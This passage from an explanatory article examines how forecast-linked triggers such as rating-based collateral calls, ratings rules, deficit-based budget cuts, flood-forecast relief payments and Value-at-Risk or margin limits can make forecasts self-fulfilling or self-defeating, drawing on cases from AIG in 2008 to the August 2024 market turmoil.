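Counterparties had called for $23.4 billion in collateral before Monday, 73 per cent of Monday's total. Falling CDO prices were the main reason. Downgrades of the CDOs and of AIG, whose rating fell from AA to AA- in May, probably contributed. The Congressional Oversight Panel describes a loop between collateral calls and AIG's rating, which amounts to a credit cliff.

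AIG was also losing cash in a business that had little to do with the swaps. Its life insurance companies lent out bonds, mostly for a month at a time, and took cash from the borrowers as collateral. Lenders usually keep such cash in safe investments that are easy to sell. AIG had put 65 per cent of it into securities exposed to house prices, mortgage defaults or other consumer debt. When borrowers returned the bonds and asked for their cash, AIG could not sell these investments at an acceptable price. It paid out $5.2 billion on 15 September alone, and borrowers asked for about $24 billion between 12 and 30 September.

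The firms that had borrowed securities from AIG asked for their cash collateral back because they no longer trusted the company, much as depositors withdraw their money in a bank run. They were in effect declining to renew short-term loans to AIG, and no downgrade obliged them to do so.

AIG was also losing access to commercial paper, the short-term unsecured debt that companies sell to cover everyday needs. On Friday 12 September, two of its finance subsidiaries could not replace all the paper falling due, and the parent had to lend them money. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *September 2008* (2011) adds that some banks were refusing to make AIG even short-term loans secured on its assets. All this happened before the downgrade, but people already expected one. S&P issued its warning the same day, and lenders who had read AIG's August report knew how much a downgrade would cost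 the company. Part of the trigger's effect may therefore have come early, because people anticipated it.

### Whether the downgrade caused the near-failure

Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said that AIG's difficulties came primarily from a lack of cash to meet collateral calls on its derivatives. Peirce (2014), in *Securities Lending and the Untold Story in the Collapse of AIG*, argues that securities lending was an equally large part of the story. In December 2005, AIG raised the share of cash from its securities borrowers that it could invest in asset-backed securities to 75 per cent, just as colleagues selling the swaps were deciding that the mortgage market had become too risky. On this account, AIG made the same bad bet through its swaps and its securities lending, and collateral clauses governed only the swaps.

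State insurance regulators told the Congressional Oversight Panel that AIG could have wound down its securities lending gradually if the cash shortage at AIG Financial Products had not frightened the borrowers. This is plausible, since borrowers had renewed their loans for months beforehand. But the regulators also had an interest in this explanation, because they had supervised the life insurers.

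AIG appears to have been close to failing even without the downgrade. Friday's unmet collateral calls ($4.5 billion) and Monday's payments to securities borrowers ($5.2 billion) came to $9.7 billion, and the parent company had $8 billion in its account. The comparison is rough because AIG disputed some of the calls and fear of a downgrade may have prompted some of Monday's withdrawals. By 1 October AIG had drawn about $62 billion of its emergency loan, according to the Federal Reserve's *American International Group (AIG), Maiden Lane II and III*, about three times the $20 billion of demands that the Panel attributes to the downgrades.

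AIG told the New York Fed on Friday that it had enough cash for about two weeks. The downgrades cut that to a day or two, and selling assets or arranging a private loan would have taken longer. JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs drew up terms for a $75 billion loan from a group of banks. But the New York Fed's general counsel told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the banks chose to protect their own balance sheets after Lehman failed.

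A company can fail for lack of cash even when its assets are worth more than its debts, so it matters whether AIG's losses were real. McDonald and Paulson estimate that AIG lost more than $30 billion on the swaps and at least $21 billion on securities lending. Without capital that the rescue made possible, eight of AIG's eleven largest American life insurers would have ended 2008 with negative regulatory capital. New York's insurance department, however, maintained that the subsidiaries had enough resources to handle the securities-lending problem themselves.

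AIG's executives had argued, wrongly, that the mortgage securities would pay in full if everyone waited. By October 2014, write-downs had reached 12 per cent of the original value of the CDOs that AIG had insured, and 5 per cent for the securities bought with borrowers' cash. About a third of the principal was still outstanding.

Still, these write-downs were far smaller than the fall in prices on which AIG had to post collateral. In late 2008 a company set up by the New York Fed bought the insured CDOs for 47 per cent of their face value. It sold most of them in 2012 and made 35 per cent on the purchase, including interest and repayments. McDonald and Paulson do not conclude that the 2008 prices were wrong, since a buyer at the time took a large risk and could expect a high return. But a clause tied to market prices requires a company to post cash against a feared loss long before anyone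 knows whether it will occur.

AIG lost $99.3 billion in 2008, slightly more than the $95.8 billion of equity it had at the start of the year. The annual figure includes the worst months of the crisis, so it does not show that AIG was insolvent on 15 September. Losses on the swaps and securities lending together were about $50 billion by the time of the rescue. Officials at the Federal Reserve were unsure that week whether AIG was insolvent or only short of cash.

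The downgrade probably made AIG much more likely to default within the following week, but it probably raised the chance of default within the following year by much less, because AIG was likely to run out of money anyway. Credit ratings are meant to measure default risk over periods longer than a week, so the downgrade had a modest effect on the risk it was meant to measure.

### Scoring the downgrade

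On Tuesday 16 September the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG $85 billion, and total government support eventually reached $182 billion. AIG did not default, so anyone who checks the agencies' ratings against their default records will count it as an A- company that survived.

Yet A- is three steps above the lowest investment grade and indicates a small chance of default. AIG had that rating on a morning when, in the Panel's judgement, the company was about to fail. If the government had refused to help, the new rating would have been self-fulfilling and still much too optimistic, like the forecast of 0.35 for the borrower whose true risk became 0.60.

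The agencies could argue that they had allowed for a rescue. A rating can properly include the chance that a government will step in, and in 2010 the Panel found that government support was raising AIG's rating by five levels. But on the afternoon of the downgrades, US Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson told reporters that the talks in New York had nothing to do with a government loan. It is impossible to tell from one outcome whether the agencies judged the chance of a rescue well or were lucky.

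The rescue hides how accurate the forecast was, and this problem extends beyond AIG. In the threshold model, a rescue is a second action that cancels the effect of the first before anyone can observe it. Governments are most likely to intervene when a failure would be large and sudden, and a big rating trigger helps make a failure both. Default records may therefore be missing some of the cases in which triggers did the most harm.

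## Laws, investment rules and relief funds that act on a forecast

The contract clauses that drained cash from Enron and AIG bound only the parties that signed them, but a rule written by a legislature, regulator or market index compiler can make thousands of institutions act on one forecast at once. American regulators have tied bond holdings to credit ratings since 1931, and a 1985 US law tied federal spending to a projected deficit. In 2020, the United Nations released relief money for Bangladesh in response to a flood forecast.

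### Ratings in regulation and index rules

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission describes two main ways American rules used credit ratings before 2010. Some rules set the capital, or loss-absorbing funds, that an institution had to hold against a bond. Under a 2001 rule for mortgage-backed and similar securities, a bank needed five times as much capital for a BBB security as for an AAA one, and ten times as much for a BB one. A downgrade from BBB to BB, the step from investment grade to junk, therefore doubled the requirement. Other rules banned certain investments. From 1989, savings associations could not buy or keep corporate debt below investment grade. Money market funds could buy rated debt only in the two highest short-term categories.

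Index compilers impose a similar rule on funds that promise to track an index. Bloomberg's main index of US corporate bonds includes a bond only while the middle of its three ratings is investment grade, and drops it at the end of the month in which that changes. A tracking fund then sells the bond to match the index, whatever its manager thinks of the company.

Insurers are the best-studied sellers of downgraded bonds. State regulators have required them to hold more capital against lower-rated bonds since 1951. In the early 2000s, a life insurer needed capital worth 1.3 per cent of a BBB bond but 4.6 per cent of a BB bond. Insurers also held over a third of all investment-grade corporate bonds, so a downgrade to junk put many of a bond's owners under pressure to sell at the same time.

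Ellul, Jotikasthira and Lundblad, in *Regulatory Pressure and Fire Sales in the Corporate Bond Market* (2009; final version 2011), examined insurers' trades from 2001 to 2005. A downgrade usually comes with bad news, which might persuade anyone to sell, so they compared insurers with more and less room under the capital rules. Those with less room were more likely to sell downgraded bonds. The bonds most exposed to this pressure fell in price and later recovered, and the effect was larger when the insurance industry was in distress and other buyers were short of capital. The recovery is important evidence that the pressure to sell lowered prices, because bad news about a company would have lowered them permanently.

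A capital charge makes a downgraded bond more expensive to hold but does not forbid holding it, so an insurer with spare capital need not rush to sell, and r is below 1. Studies that compare two bonds from the same issuer on the same date, to exclude the effect of news about the issuer, do find fire sales but link them only weakly to funds in distress.

The price also depends on who can buy. Mutual funds bought fewer such bonds after the regulatory changes that followed the 2008 crisis. Rapp and Waibel (2025) found that when regulation pushes investors to sell corporate bonds, American bank dealers don't keep the bonds but sell them to other firms at lower prices. They attribute this mainly to capital rules that don't vary with risk. Some of the price fall after a downgrade may therefore come from rules that don't use ratings.

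Forced selling has a weaker effect on default than a collateral call does. When an insurer sells a bond to another investor, the company that issued it loses no cash. The harm comes later, if the company has to borrow again while its bonds are cheap and investors demand a higher interest rate. A company with no debt falling due for five years may be barely affected. In the threshold model, q1 − q0 is therefore small for most companies and large for those that must refinance soon.

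The Commission describes a longer chain of events in 2007 and 2008. The agencies downgraded bond insurers and therefore also downgraded the securities those firms had guaranteed. The securities' lower ratings raised capital requirements for their holders and obliged money market funds to sell into a falling market. The rules thus let a forecast about one company affect the price of other borrowers' debts.

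### Section 939A and the ratings that remain

Congress tried to cut this link in 2010 with section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the financial crisis. The Federal Reserve's *Report on Credit Ratings* (2011) explains that each federal agency had a year to find every rule that required an assessment of a security's creditworthiness or referred to credit ratings. The agency then had to replace the ratings with its own standard. Section 939 dealt with ratings in statutes, including the one governing savings associations, according to the University of Cincinnati College of Law.

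Removing the ratings was easier than replacing them. De Pascalis (2016), in *Reducing regulatory reliance on credit ratings to address investors' over-reliance*, identifies the lack of a valid and universally accepted alternative as a crucial influence on what the agencies did. National banks now have to judge for themselves whether an issuer can repay. This puts a person back into the process, but it also lets a bank assess its own investments.

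In June 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) removed credit ratings from Regulation M, a set of rules against manipulating prices during a securities offering. The new standard uses credit risk models, which SEC commissioner Lizarraga (2023) supported as a way to minimise evasion and manipulation. Certain bonds now qualify for an exemption if the issuer's modelled chance of default over the next year is below 0.055 per cent. The exemption still depends on a forecast, but the forecast now comes from a model instead of a rating, and the threshold is an explicit probability.

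Section 939A binds only federal agencies. State insurance regulators still used ratings in 2025 and 2026 to set capital charges for most corporate bonds, so the pressure that Ellul and colleagues measured remains. Index compilers and private lenders can also still use ratings. Outside the United States, the Basel standards for bank capital use external ratings to determine how much capital a loan or bond requires, according to the American law firm Chapman and Cutler. A downgrade can therefore raise a European bank's capital requirement without changing an American bank's.

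### Budget cuts tied to a projected deficit

The US Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985 set a maximum federal deficit for each year, falling to zero by 1991. If the deficit was forecast to exceed that year's maximum, the law required automatic spending cuts, called sequestration.

The original procedure began each August. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and Congress's own Congressional Budget Office each projected the deficit for the fiscal year starting in October, and they averaged their figures. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit agency, reviewed the result and reported the cuts required. The president then had to order exactly those cuts, half from defence and half from other programmes, unless Congress found the savings another way. Social Security pensions and interest on the debt were exempt. In most years, with all figures in billions of dollars,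 the rule was:

cut = projected deficit − target, if the difference is more than 10; otherwise no cut.

Because of the $10 billion allowance, the required cut jumped from zero to more than $10 billion once the projected deficit passed the threshold. With a target of $100 billion, a projected deficit of $109.9 billion required no cut, while one of $110.1 billion required a cut of $10.1 billion. Lowering the projection by $0.2 billion could therefore avoid $10.1 billion in cuts. The forecast was also self-defeating by design, since the cuts were meant to prevent the projected deficit.

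In *Bowsher v. Synar*, in July 1986, the Supreme Court struck down the Comptroller General's role in the automatic cuts. Congress could remove the Comptroller General from office, and the Court held that an officer whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. The Court rejected the argument by the law's defenders that the task was essentially mechanical, because the Comptroller General had to interpret the act and judge the economic facts to arrive at a number. The law's fallback required Congress to pass the cuts by an ordinary vote, so they were no longer automatic. Congress voted to confirm the $11.7 billion of cuts already made for 1986.

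In 1987 Congress restored the trigger and relaxed the targets. It made the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) solely responsible for the projection that determined whether cuts took effect. This solved the constitutional problem, but OMB worked for the president, whose own programmes the cuts would hit.

| Fiscal year | Target deficit in force ($ billion) | Actual deficit ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
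| 1986 | 172 | 221 |
| 1987 | 144 | 150 |
| 1988 | 144 | 155 |
| 1989 | 136 | 153 |
| 1990 | 100 | 221 |

The actual deficit exceeded the target every year, and from 1988 it did so by more than the allowance. Yet the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Origins of the Sequester* counts the cuts of 1986 as the only significant ones in the law's first 25 years. The trigger depended on a projection made around the start of the year, and the law required no further cuts if the projection proved too low. Congress and the administration could also move payments from one fiscal year to another, and these shifts followed the incentives in the rules.

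The pattern fits the charge that officials shaded their projections to avoid cuts, but does not prove it. Administrations had been optimistic before any trigger existed. In 1981, for example, the Reagan administration expected a balanced budget by 1984. A fair test would compare forecast errors before and after the law. The US Treasury's *Government Forecasts and Budget Projections* provides a baseline, with errors for fiscal years 1976 to 1986. The largest miss also fits the charge poorly. In October 1989 OMB projected a 1990 deficit of about $116 billion, high enough to trigger a cut of about $16 billion, yet the actual deficit was about $105 billion higher than projected. More than half of that gap came from the rescue of failed savings associations, and a recession began in July 1990.

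The 1991 budget is better evidence. In January 1990 the president's budget forecast a deficit just within the $64 billion target. By July, OMB expected the deficit to exceed the target by about $100 billion. The economy had weakened, but by then the administration was also negotiating with Congress, and the prospect of enormous cuts gave both sides a reason to settle. OMB may have gone from wanting to avoid triggering the cuts to wanting to use them as a threat. According to Mitchell's *The Results Are in on the 1990 Budget Agreement*, opponents of the resulting deal said it raised taxes merely to escape the scheduled cuts. In practice, Congress replaced the deficit targets with spending limits and a requirement to pay for new measures, which depended less on economic forecasts.

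Supporters thought the law had worked even though it led to few actual cuts. The Heritage Foundation's *Save the Gramm-Rudman Sequester* complained that critics were ignoring a vast improvement, and the deficit fell by about $70 billion between 1986 and 1987. If the threat of cuts alone persuaded Congress to save money, counting only the actual cuts understates the law's effect.

### Relief paid before the flood

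Relief agencies usually raise money after a disaster, which can delay help for months. Under anticipatory action, they agree in advance on a forecast threshold, a plan and a source of money. The United Nations did this for floods on the Jamuna River in Bangladesh, setting aside $5.34 million in its Central Emergency Response Fund (*Anticipatory Humanitarian Action*, 2020).

The trigger had two stages, both tied to a gauge at Bahadurabad, where the river enters its Bangladeshi flood plain. The first released money for preparations if a forecast made ten days ahead gave more than a 50 per cent chance that the flow would exceed 100,000 cubic metres a second for three days. The second released the aid when Bangladesh's Flood Forecasting and Warning Centre predicted, up to five days ahead, that the water would rise 0.85 metres above the official danger level. The planners had wanted a threshold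 of 1 metre, the height at which water enters many houses. *Flood 2020, Trigger Analysis Bangladesh* (Hassan, 2021) explains that they lowered it because the forecasts were typically wrong by 15 to 30 centimetres.

The first trigger went off on 4 July 2020, and the fund launched its allocation within four hours. The second followed on 11 July. The World Food Programme (WFP) began sending households 4,500 taka each (about $53) on 14 July, the day the river crossed the threshold and two days before it peaked at the gauge. Because the flood took time to spread, the money arrived an average of seven days before the local peak. In 2019, cash from the same fund arrived 100 days after the peak.

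The fund released the money almost automatically, but WFP paid only 23,434 of the 40,000 households it had chosen. The rest went unpaid mostly because they lacked a working account with bKash, the only mobile-payment company WFP had hired in time. Measured from trigger to household, r was about 0.59.

That obstacle created a comparison group for *The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 6,803 households selected for payment and 2,235 that had missed out because of problems with their accounts.

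| Outcome | Households not selected | Difference for households selected |
|---|---|---|
| Took any action to prepare for the flood | 53% | +5.7 points |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | +3.9 points |
| Lost small livestock | 31% | −2.7 points |
| An adult went a whole day without food during the flood | 29% | −18.1 points |
| Children ate three meals the day before the survey, about three months later | 80% | +4 points |

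The hunger figure is the most striking but the least certain, because it comes from a smaller survey in which people recalled the flood five months later. WFP did not assign the payments at random, and recipients were slightly better educated. An unexpected payment can also serve as a flood warning, so some of the benefit may have come from the warning rather than the money.

In *Fast Action for Floods*, Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (2025) avoided selection bias by randomly assigning villages to receive the same sum early or late. The trial covered 138 villages in Nepal in 2022 and 300 in Bangladesh in 2024. Soon after the flood, households paid early were 4.2 percentage points more likely to have an acceptable diet, and they reported less depression and higher life satisfaction. The two groups were similar once the others had been paid, so early payment brought a temporary benefit and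 no later disadvantage. But in Nepal even the early payments arrived after the flood had peaked, so the trial is better evidence for paying quickly than for paying before a flood.

Neither study measures the cost of acting on a false alarm. When the planners checked the warning centre's five-day forecasts against the ordinary danger level at another gauge, the forecasts had predicted 67 per cent of floods, and 29 per cent of the alarms were false. The ten-day model did worse in Hassan's historical test. Since 1987 it would have set off the first trigger five times, and the river reached the second threshold on only two of those occasions. It would also have missed three floods that reached the second threshold. A false alarm at the first stage wastes only some preparation, which is a good reason for having two stages. If the second-stage alarm is false, the cash still goes to poor families,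 though less may be left for the next real flood.

*A decision‐led evaluation approach for flood forecasting system developments* (Hossain, 2023) found that stricter triggers, with thresholds adjusted for lead time, reduced false alarms from the global model in Bangladesh but also detected fewer floods.

The system has grown since the pilot. WFP's *Anticipatory Action in Bangladesh* (2025) reports that it reached 478,140 people in July 2024 and that the agency has registered 500,000 households in advance. The UN updated the plan in 2025. In April 2026 WFP acted on forecasts of flash floods, which are harder to predict. It checked rainfall forecasts as well as river levels to reduce the risk of a false alarm.

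### Scoring a forecast that people have acted on

Relief payments cannot change the height of a river, so anyone can compare the forecast level with the gauge. Hassan did this and found that the river crossed the threshold on 14 July 2020, a day earlier than the warning centre had predicted.

Forecasters increasingly predict the harm a flood will do as well as its height, because a relief agency needs to know where people will suffer. These impact forecasts can be self-defeating. Suppose one had predicted that 29 per cent of households would include an adult who went a day without food. By Pople and colleagues' estimates, it would have been right for households without the payment and 18 percentage points too high for those selected to receive it. A reviewer who looked only at the recipients might conclude that the forecaster had exaggerated and recommend a higher threshold for payment, which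 would withhold help from people who needed it.

Geoversity's *The power of impact based weather forecasting* advises forecasters to account for the effect of preventive measures when they compare predictions with outcomes. That requires an estimate of q0, the risk without the action, which a comparison group like the one in 2020 can supply. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) proposes a consistent way to score multi-level warnings based on forecasts of either a hazard's severity or its impact, but even a well-designed score cannot supply q0 alone. If the warning reduced the impact, the score would compare the forecast with the reduced impact instead of the impact expected without the warning.

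Hassan avoided the problem by comparing the predicted impacts with a later map that was also derived from flood depth. The forecast picked out 133 local areas and the later map 129, but there were large differences within those totals. In Kurigram district, the forecast picked out 24 areas and the later map 41. Because both maps estimated damage from water depth, the comparison could test where the flood went but not how much families lost.

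### What the forecasters stand to gain

A rating agency has the same reason to avoid a downgrade that forces investors to sell a client's bonds as one that raises the client's interest rate. When the SEC first tied brokers' capital requirements to ratings in 1975, it feared that demand for high ratings would inflate them, so it accepted ratings only from agencies it had recognised. This kept unknown firms out but did not change the established agencies' incentives.

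OMB had a similar reason to stay below its threshold. Organisations involved in disaster relief have the opposite incentive, because they receive money when a trigger is reached. The Bangladesh Red Crescent led the team that confirmed whether the river forecasts had reached the triggers, and the same plan gave the Red Cross and Red Crescent a grant, from WFP's $4.25 million share, to pay 6,000 households.

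There is little sign that this distorted the decision in 2020. Outside bodies produced the forecasts, and the team recorded them twice a day. When the river rose above the threshold for 39 hours at the end of June, the team did not activate the plan, which required a predicted duration of three days. On 4 July the team acted on the global model, although the national centre's five-day forecast showed the water falling. The plan allowed either a global or a national forecast to trigger the first stage, and the predicted flood did occur.

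The choice of threshold gives the agencies more discretion. The planners intended the second trigger to mark roughly a one-in-ten-year flood, but the river passed that level in four of the five years from 2016 to 2020. Hassan suggests that climate change and changes in the riverbed may be responsible. An agency that benefits from frequent payments has little reason to raise the threshold quickly. However, WFP's later plan raised the first trigger from a one-in-five-year flow to a one-in-ten-year flow.

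## Risk forecasts that force sales

Banks, investment funds and clearing houses forecast how much they could lose, and their rules make them cut their positions when the forecast gets too high. A bank checks its risk limit against a new forecast every day, whereas budget laws and relief plans are triggered by forecasts a few times a year at most. If many of these institutions sell at once, prices swing more widely, so the selling can make a forecast of wider swings come true.

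### From a loss forecast to an order to sell

A Value-at-Risk (VaR) figure needs a period and a probability. The one-day VaR at 99 per cent is the smallest amount that a portfolio's loss over the next day has no more than a 1 per cent chance of exceeding. Hattori (2023), in *VaRショックについて* ("On the VaR shock"), describes the usual calculation. A bank takes the standard deviation of past price changes, known as volatility, and multiplies it by 2.33, because a normal distribution puts 1 per cent of outcomes further than that on the losing side of the average. Ignoring the small average daily return,

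VaR = 2.33 × forecast daily volatility × value of the position.

Many banks also set a limit on VaR. If the limit equals the bank's capital, the largest position the bank may hold is its capital divided by (2.33 × forecast volatility).

Suppose a bank has $10 million of capital and borrows the rest of the money it invests. When its model forecasts daily volatility of 2 per cent, the bank is allowed to hold about $215 million of securities. A few days of large price moves in both directions then raise the forecast to 2.5 per cent but leave the bank's capital unchanged. The permitted position falls to about $172 million, so the bank must sell about $43 million of securities, whatever its traders think they are worth.

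The effect of the sale depends on how far it pushes down the price. Other banks feed the same past prices into similar models, so they may well be selling on the same day. The table follows the bank through two possible outcomes, assuming it completes its sales before the price falls. The bank's model updates the square of volatility by weighting the old forecast at 94 per cent and the latest day's price change at 6 per cent.

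| After the first sale ($ million, except volatility) | If the price falls 1% | If the price falls 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Capital left | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Value of securities still held | 170 | 167 |
| New volatility forecast | 2.44% | 2.53% |
| New permitted position | 146 | 82 |
| Second round of sales | 24 | 84 |

If the price falls in proportion to the amount sold, the loop on the left dies out, and the third round of sales is only about $10 million. On the right, the second round of sales lowers the price by nearly 6 per cent and wipes out almost all the remaining capital.

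The second round of sales comes mostly from the lost capital. With its original $10 million, the bank could have held $169 million at a forecast of 2.53 per cent and would not have had to sell more. On the left, the 1 per cent drop is smaller than the volatility the model had forecast, so the forecast falls. The bank still has to sell because it has borrowed heavily. Its holdings are 17 times its capital, so a 1 per cent fall in price costs it 17 per cent of its capital.

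In practice, a risk department instructs a manager to cut risk, and the manager has some choice about how. Hattori lists ways to do so without selling a bond, such as interest rate swaps or a pair of options that gains value when the bond loses value. Records of bond sales can therefore omit part of the response, and this hedging can still push prices in the same direction as bond sales would.

### Volatility as a fixed point

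*Balance Sheet Capacity and Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2011) analyzes what happens when everyone knows about this loop and forecasts accurately. In the paper, "endogenous risk" means the volatility that the financial system's own reactions add to what news alone would cause.

The basic model has one risky asset and two groups of investors. Banks care only about expected return over the next instant, but their VaR must not exceed their capital, V. They always invest up to that limit. Value investors, such as pension funds, buy more when the price falls below a benchmark. Random shocks to the benchmark are the only source of news, and without banks these shocks would produce a volatility of s.

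Banks choose their positions using a perceived volatility, p. Their trading then affects the actual volatility, σ:

σ = s + (V / α²δ) × (p + V × dp/dV).

Here α is the multiple in the VaR formula (2.33 in the example above) and δ measures how strongly value investors respond to price. The first term in the last bracket reflects gains and losses that change the banks' capital and so their buying. The second reflects the change in perceived volatility that follows. In equilibrium the perception is correct, so p = σ. Equilibrium risk is thus a fixed point of the map from perceived to actual risk, or, in the terms used earlier, a self-consistent forecast. Solving the equation gives

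σ = s × x × e^(−x) × Ei(x), where x = α²δ / V.

Ei is the exponential integral, a standard function with Ei(x) = −∫ e^(−u)/u du, taken from −x to infinity.

In the paper's numerical example, α is 2.7, δ is 6 and s, the volatility that news alone would cause, is 45 per cent a year. When the banks' capital is 60 units, the formula gives a volatility of 18 per cent. At 25 units volatility is 56 per cent, and at 15 units it is 67 per cent. With almost no capital, the banks are too small to affect volatility, which returns to 45 per cent.

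The banks switch from damping volatility to amplifying it when their capital falls below about 32 units. Their buying raises the price above what value investors alone would pay, and this support grows with the product of volatility and capital. Below 32 units, a loss of capital reduces the support, so the price falls by more than the original shock. Above 32 units, volatility rises proportionally faster than capital falls, so the support grows and cushions the shock. Danielsson and colleagues attribute this to how tightly the limit binds. It barely restricts well-capitalised banks, which behave almost like unconstrained traders and absorb what others want to sell, while banks with depleted capital have to sell as the market falls.

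The model has only one self-consistent forecast for each level of capital, once the paper adds the natural condition that prices carry no risk when there are no shocks. This differs from Manso's model of credit ratings, where a lenient and a strict policy could both be accurate. Here the predictor cannot choose among outcomes, and even a perfectly accurate VaR forecast makes crises worse.

Real risk models are less accurate than this. In *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (2010), the same three economists note that nearly all of them assume the bank's own trading cannot affect prices. They argue that this assumption is harmless on perhaps 99.9 per cent of trading days. But it makes models understate risk in calm periods, when banks are building up positions, and overstate it in a crisis.

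The five large independent American investment banks behaved much as the model assumes. Their borrowing relative to capital rose when their assets grew and fell when their assets shrank, while their capital grew fairly steadily. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction, because the economists chose rough parameter values instead of estimating them from data. They also assumed that banks look only an instant ahead, which rules out a bank that keeps spare capital to buy in a crisis.

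### Volatility targets and margin

Some funds try to keep volatility constant by adjusting how much they invest:

share invested in risky assets = target volatility / forecast volatility.

A fund with a 10 per cent volatility target invests all its money when the volatility forecast is 10 per cent and 80 per cent of it when the forecast is 12.5 per cent. If the forecast rises from 10 to 12.5 per cent, the fund sells a fifth of its holdings, the same proportion as the bank in the example. But if the fund hasn't borrowed, a price fall never lowers its capital by a larger percentage than its holdings, so it has to sell again only if the forecast rises again.

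Risk-parity funds divide their investments so that each kind of asset contributes a similar amount of risk, and they often borrow to hold more bonds. J.P. Morgan analysts quoted by Business Recorder called these funds strict VaR investors and warned that their growth could worsen a sell-off in Japanese bonds. This warning is an inference from the funds' rules and is not supported by figures for what they have sold.

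Clearing houses apply a similar rule to other people's positions. A clearing house stands between the buyer and seller of a derivative and pays if either defaults. It requires a deposit from each side, called initial margin, and usually sets the amount by forecasting how far prices could move before it could close a defaulter's position. If a trader has no spare cash, a 60 per cent increase in the deposit per contract cuts the number of contracts the trader can hold by 37.5 per cent. If the resulting sales raise volatility, the clearing house may raise margins again, which economists call a margin spiral.

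Danielsson and colleagues point out that margin can force sales even from a trader whose two positions offset each other. If the positions are at separate clearing houses with no link between them, the trader owes cash on one of them whichever way the market moves, whereas a single clearing house would set the gains on one against the losses on the other. A single volatility forecast can raise initial margin for every trader at once, unlike AIG's collateral calls, which depended on its credit rating and the price of its swaps.

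### Japanese government bonds in 2003

The best-known case, the "VaR shock", is named after its mechanism. The yield on ten-year Japanese government bonds rose from about 0.4 per cent in June 2003 to 1.6 per cent by September. Bond prices fall when yields rise, and Hattori estimates that each percentage-point increase cost holders about a tenth of the bonds' value.

*Overview* (Packer and Wooldridge, 2003), written for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) that September, describes the fall in bond prices. An auction of 20-year bonds went badly on 17 June, and two days later the ten-year yield jumped by 0.16 percentage points. The higher volatility pushed investors who relied on VaR models over their limits, and their selling made prices fall further. On 4 July the yield reached 1.4 per cent before closing at 1.05 per cent.

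The typical daily move in the yield rose from 0.02 percentage points before the episode to over 0.07 points during it, according to market research quoted in Macrosynergy's *Quantitative easing and "VaR shocks"*. A bank that measured VaR on these bonds alone, and was already at its limit, would have had to cut its position by more than two-thirds. According to the same research, selling led to more selling until yields were high enough to attract buyers who ignored VaR.

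Hattori finds in central bank data that the largest Japanese banks reduced their government bond holdings in June, August and September, while regional banks hardly changed theirs. Packer and Wooldridge report that in July Japanese banks instead sold $25 billion more foreign securities than they bought, which also fits a need to cut risk.

The evidence that VaR limits forced these sales is weaker. Japanese shares rose that summer, and the banks owned many of them. Gains on shares tend to offset losses on bonds in a VaR calculation, so Hattori thinks the banks' overall VaR may have fallen. The big banks had also been moving to shorter-term bonds, which carry less risk, since the second half of 2002. Other possible causes include rising American yields, better economic news from Japan, rules that made banks sell after a fixed loss, and fading hopes that the central bank would keep buying bonds.

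Research that Hattori cites found that Japanese and American yields moved closely together in the first sell-off, from late June into July, but much less closely in the second, from late August. It attributed the second mainly to causes within Japan, including banks' hedging. VaR limits probably contributed to both, but nobody has published a count of the limits breached or the sales that followed. The finance ministry helped to end the first sell-off by announcing measures to steady the market after 4 July, and yields then stabilised until August.

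A risk limit can also disrupt a market by stopping people from buying. In the United States, holders of mortgage securities hedged against rising yields that July, which roughly doubled the gap between swap rates and Treasury yields. Several swap dealers then exceeded their own risk limits and traded less, in a market that a handful of dealers dominated. On 1 August trading dried up and the gap jumped again.

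### August 2024 and April 2025

On Friday 2 August 2024, a slightly disappointing report on American jobs lowered the S&P 500 share index by 1.8 per cent. The following Monday the TOPIX index of Japanese shares fell by 12 per cent. The VIX, an index that uses option prices to forecast the volatility of American shares, briefly rose above 60.

*The market turbulence and carry trade unwind of August 2024* (Aquilina, Lombardi and colleagues, 2024) argues that something must have amplified so large a reaction to one statistic. Many investors had borrowed yen at low interest rates to buy higher-yielding assets elsewhere. This "carry trade" loses money quickly when the yen rises, as it had been doing since July. The paper roughly estimates the size of the trade at ¥40 trillion ($250 billion).

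The clearest automatic response was a rise in margins. Japan Securities Clearing Corporation raised initial margins by 60 to 80 per cent for investors who had bet on rising share indexes, and by 43 per cent for those who had bet against Japanese government bonds. To meet these increases, investors with no spare cash would have had to close at most 38 to 44 per cent of their share-index positions and 30 per cent of their bond positions. Aquilina and colleagues do not date the increases, so some of the selling may have come before them.

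The paper's evidence for most of the forced selling is indirect. Speculators closed their bets against the yen in the futures market, but those bets had been worth only about $14 billion. Reports described margin calls in many markets. Bitcoin and Ether fell by up to 20 per cent, which suggests that investors were selling unrelated assets to raise cash. But frightened investors might have sold them without a margin call.

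The volatility forecast was partly misleading that day. BIS's *Anatomy of the VIX spike in August 2024* (2024) explains that the VIX uses the prices dealers quote for options, whether or not anyone trades at them. Dealers widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, which contributed to the index's largest one-day rise ever. A rule that cut positions according to the VIX would have been responding partly to the dealers' caution.

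By Friday 9 August the S&P 500 had made up all of that week's losses and the TOPIX most of them, without any official intervention. The rebound, like that of the bonds American insurers sold after downgrades, suggests that selling pressure had pushed prices too low, though in this case fears of a recession may also have faded. It also shows that the loop can stop on its own when enough investors are free to buy.

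The evidence on forced selling during the turmoil of April 2025, when the United States announced sweeping tariffs, is indirect and covers only cryptocurrency. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) compares seven sell-offs in Bitcoin futures on the Binance exchange, including that one. Binance no longer publishes individual forced sales, so the study tracks the number of open contracts and the balance of buying and selling pressure. Daily totals of forced sales exist, but they don't show whether a sale came before or after a fall in price.

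### Smart contracts that liquidate loans

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, the shared ledger behind a cryptocurrency, that carries out an agreement without a bank. The largest one for lending, Aave, lets people borrow one cryptocurrency against another. It tracks each loan with a health factor:

health factor = value of collateral × liquidation threshold / value of debt.

Suppose someone borrows $30,000 against 10 ether worth $4,000 each, with a threshold of 83 per cent. The health factor is 1.11. If ether falls to $3,600, it drops to 0.996. Once the health factor is below 1, anyone may repay part of the debt and take collateral worth more than they repaid.

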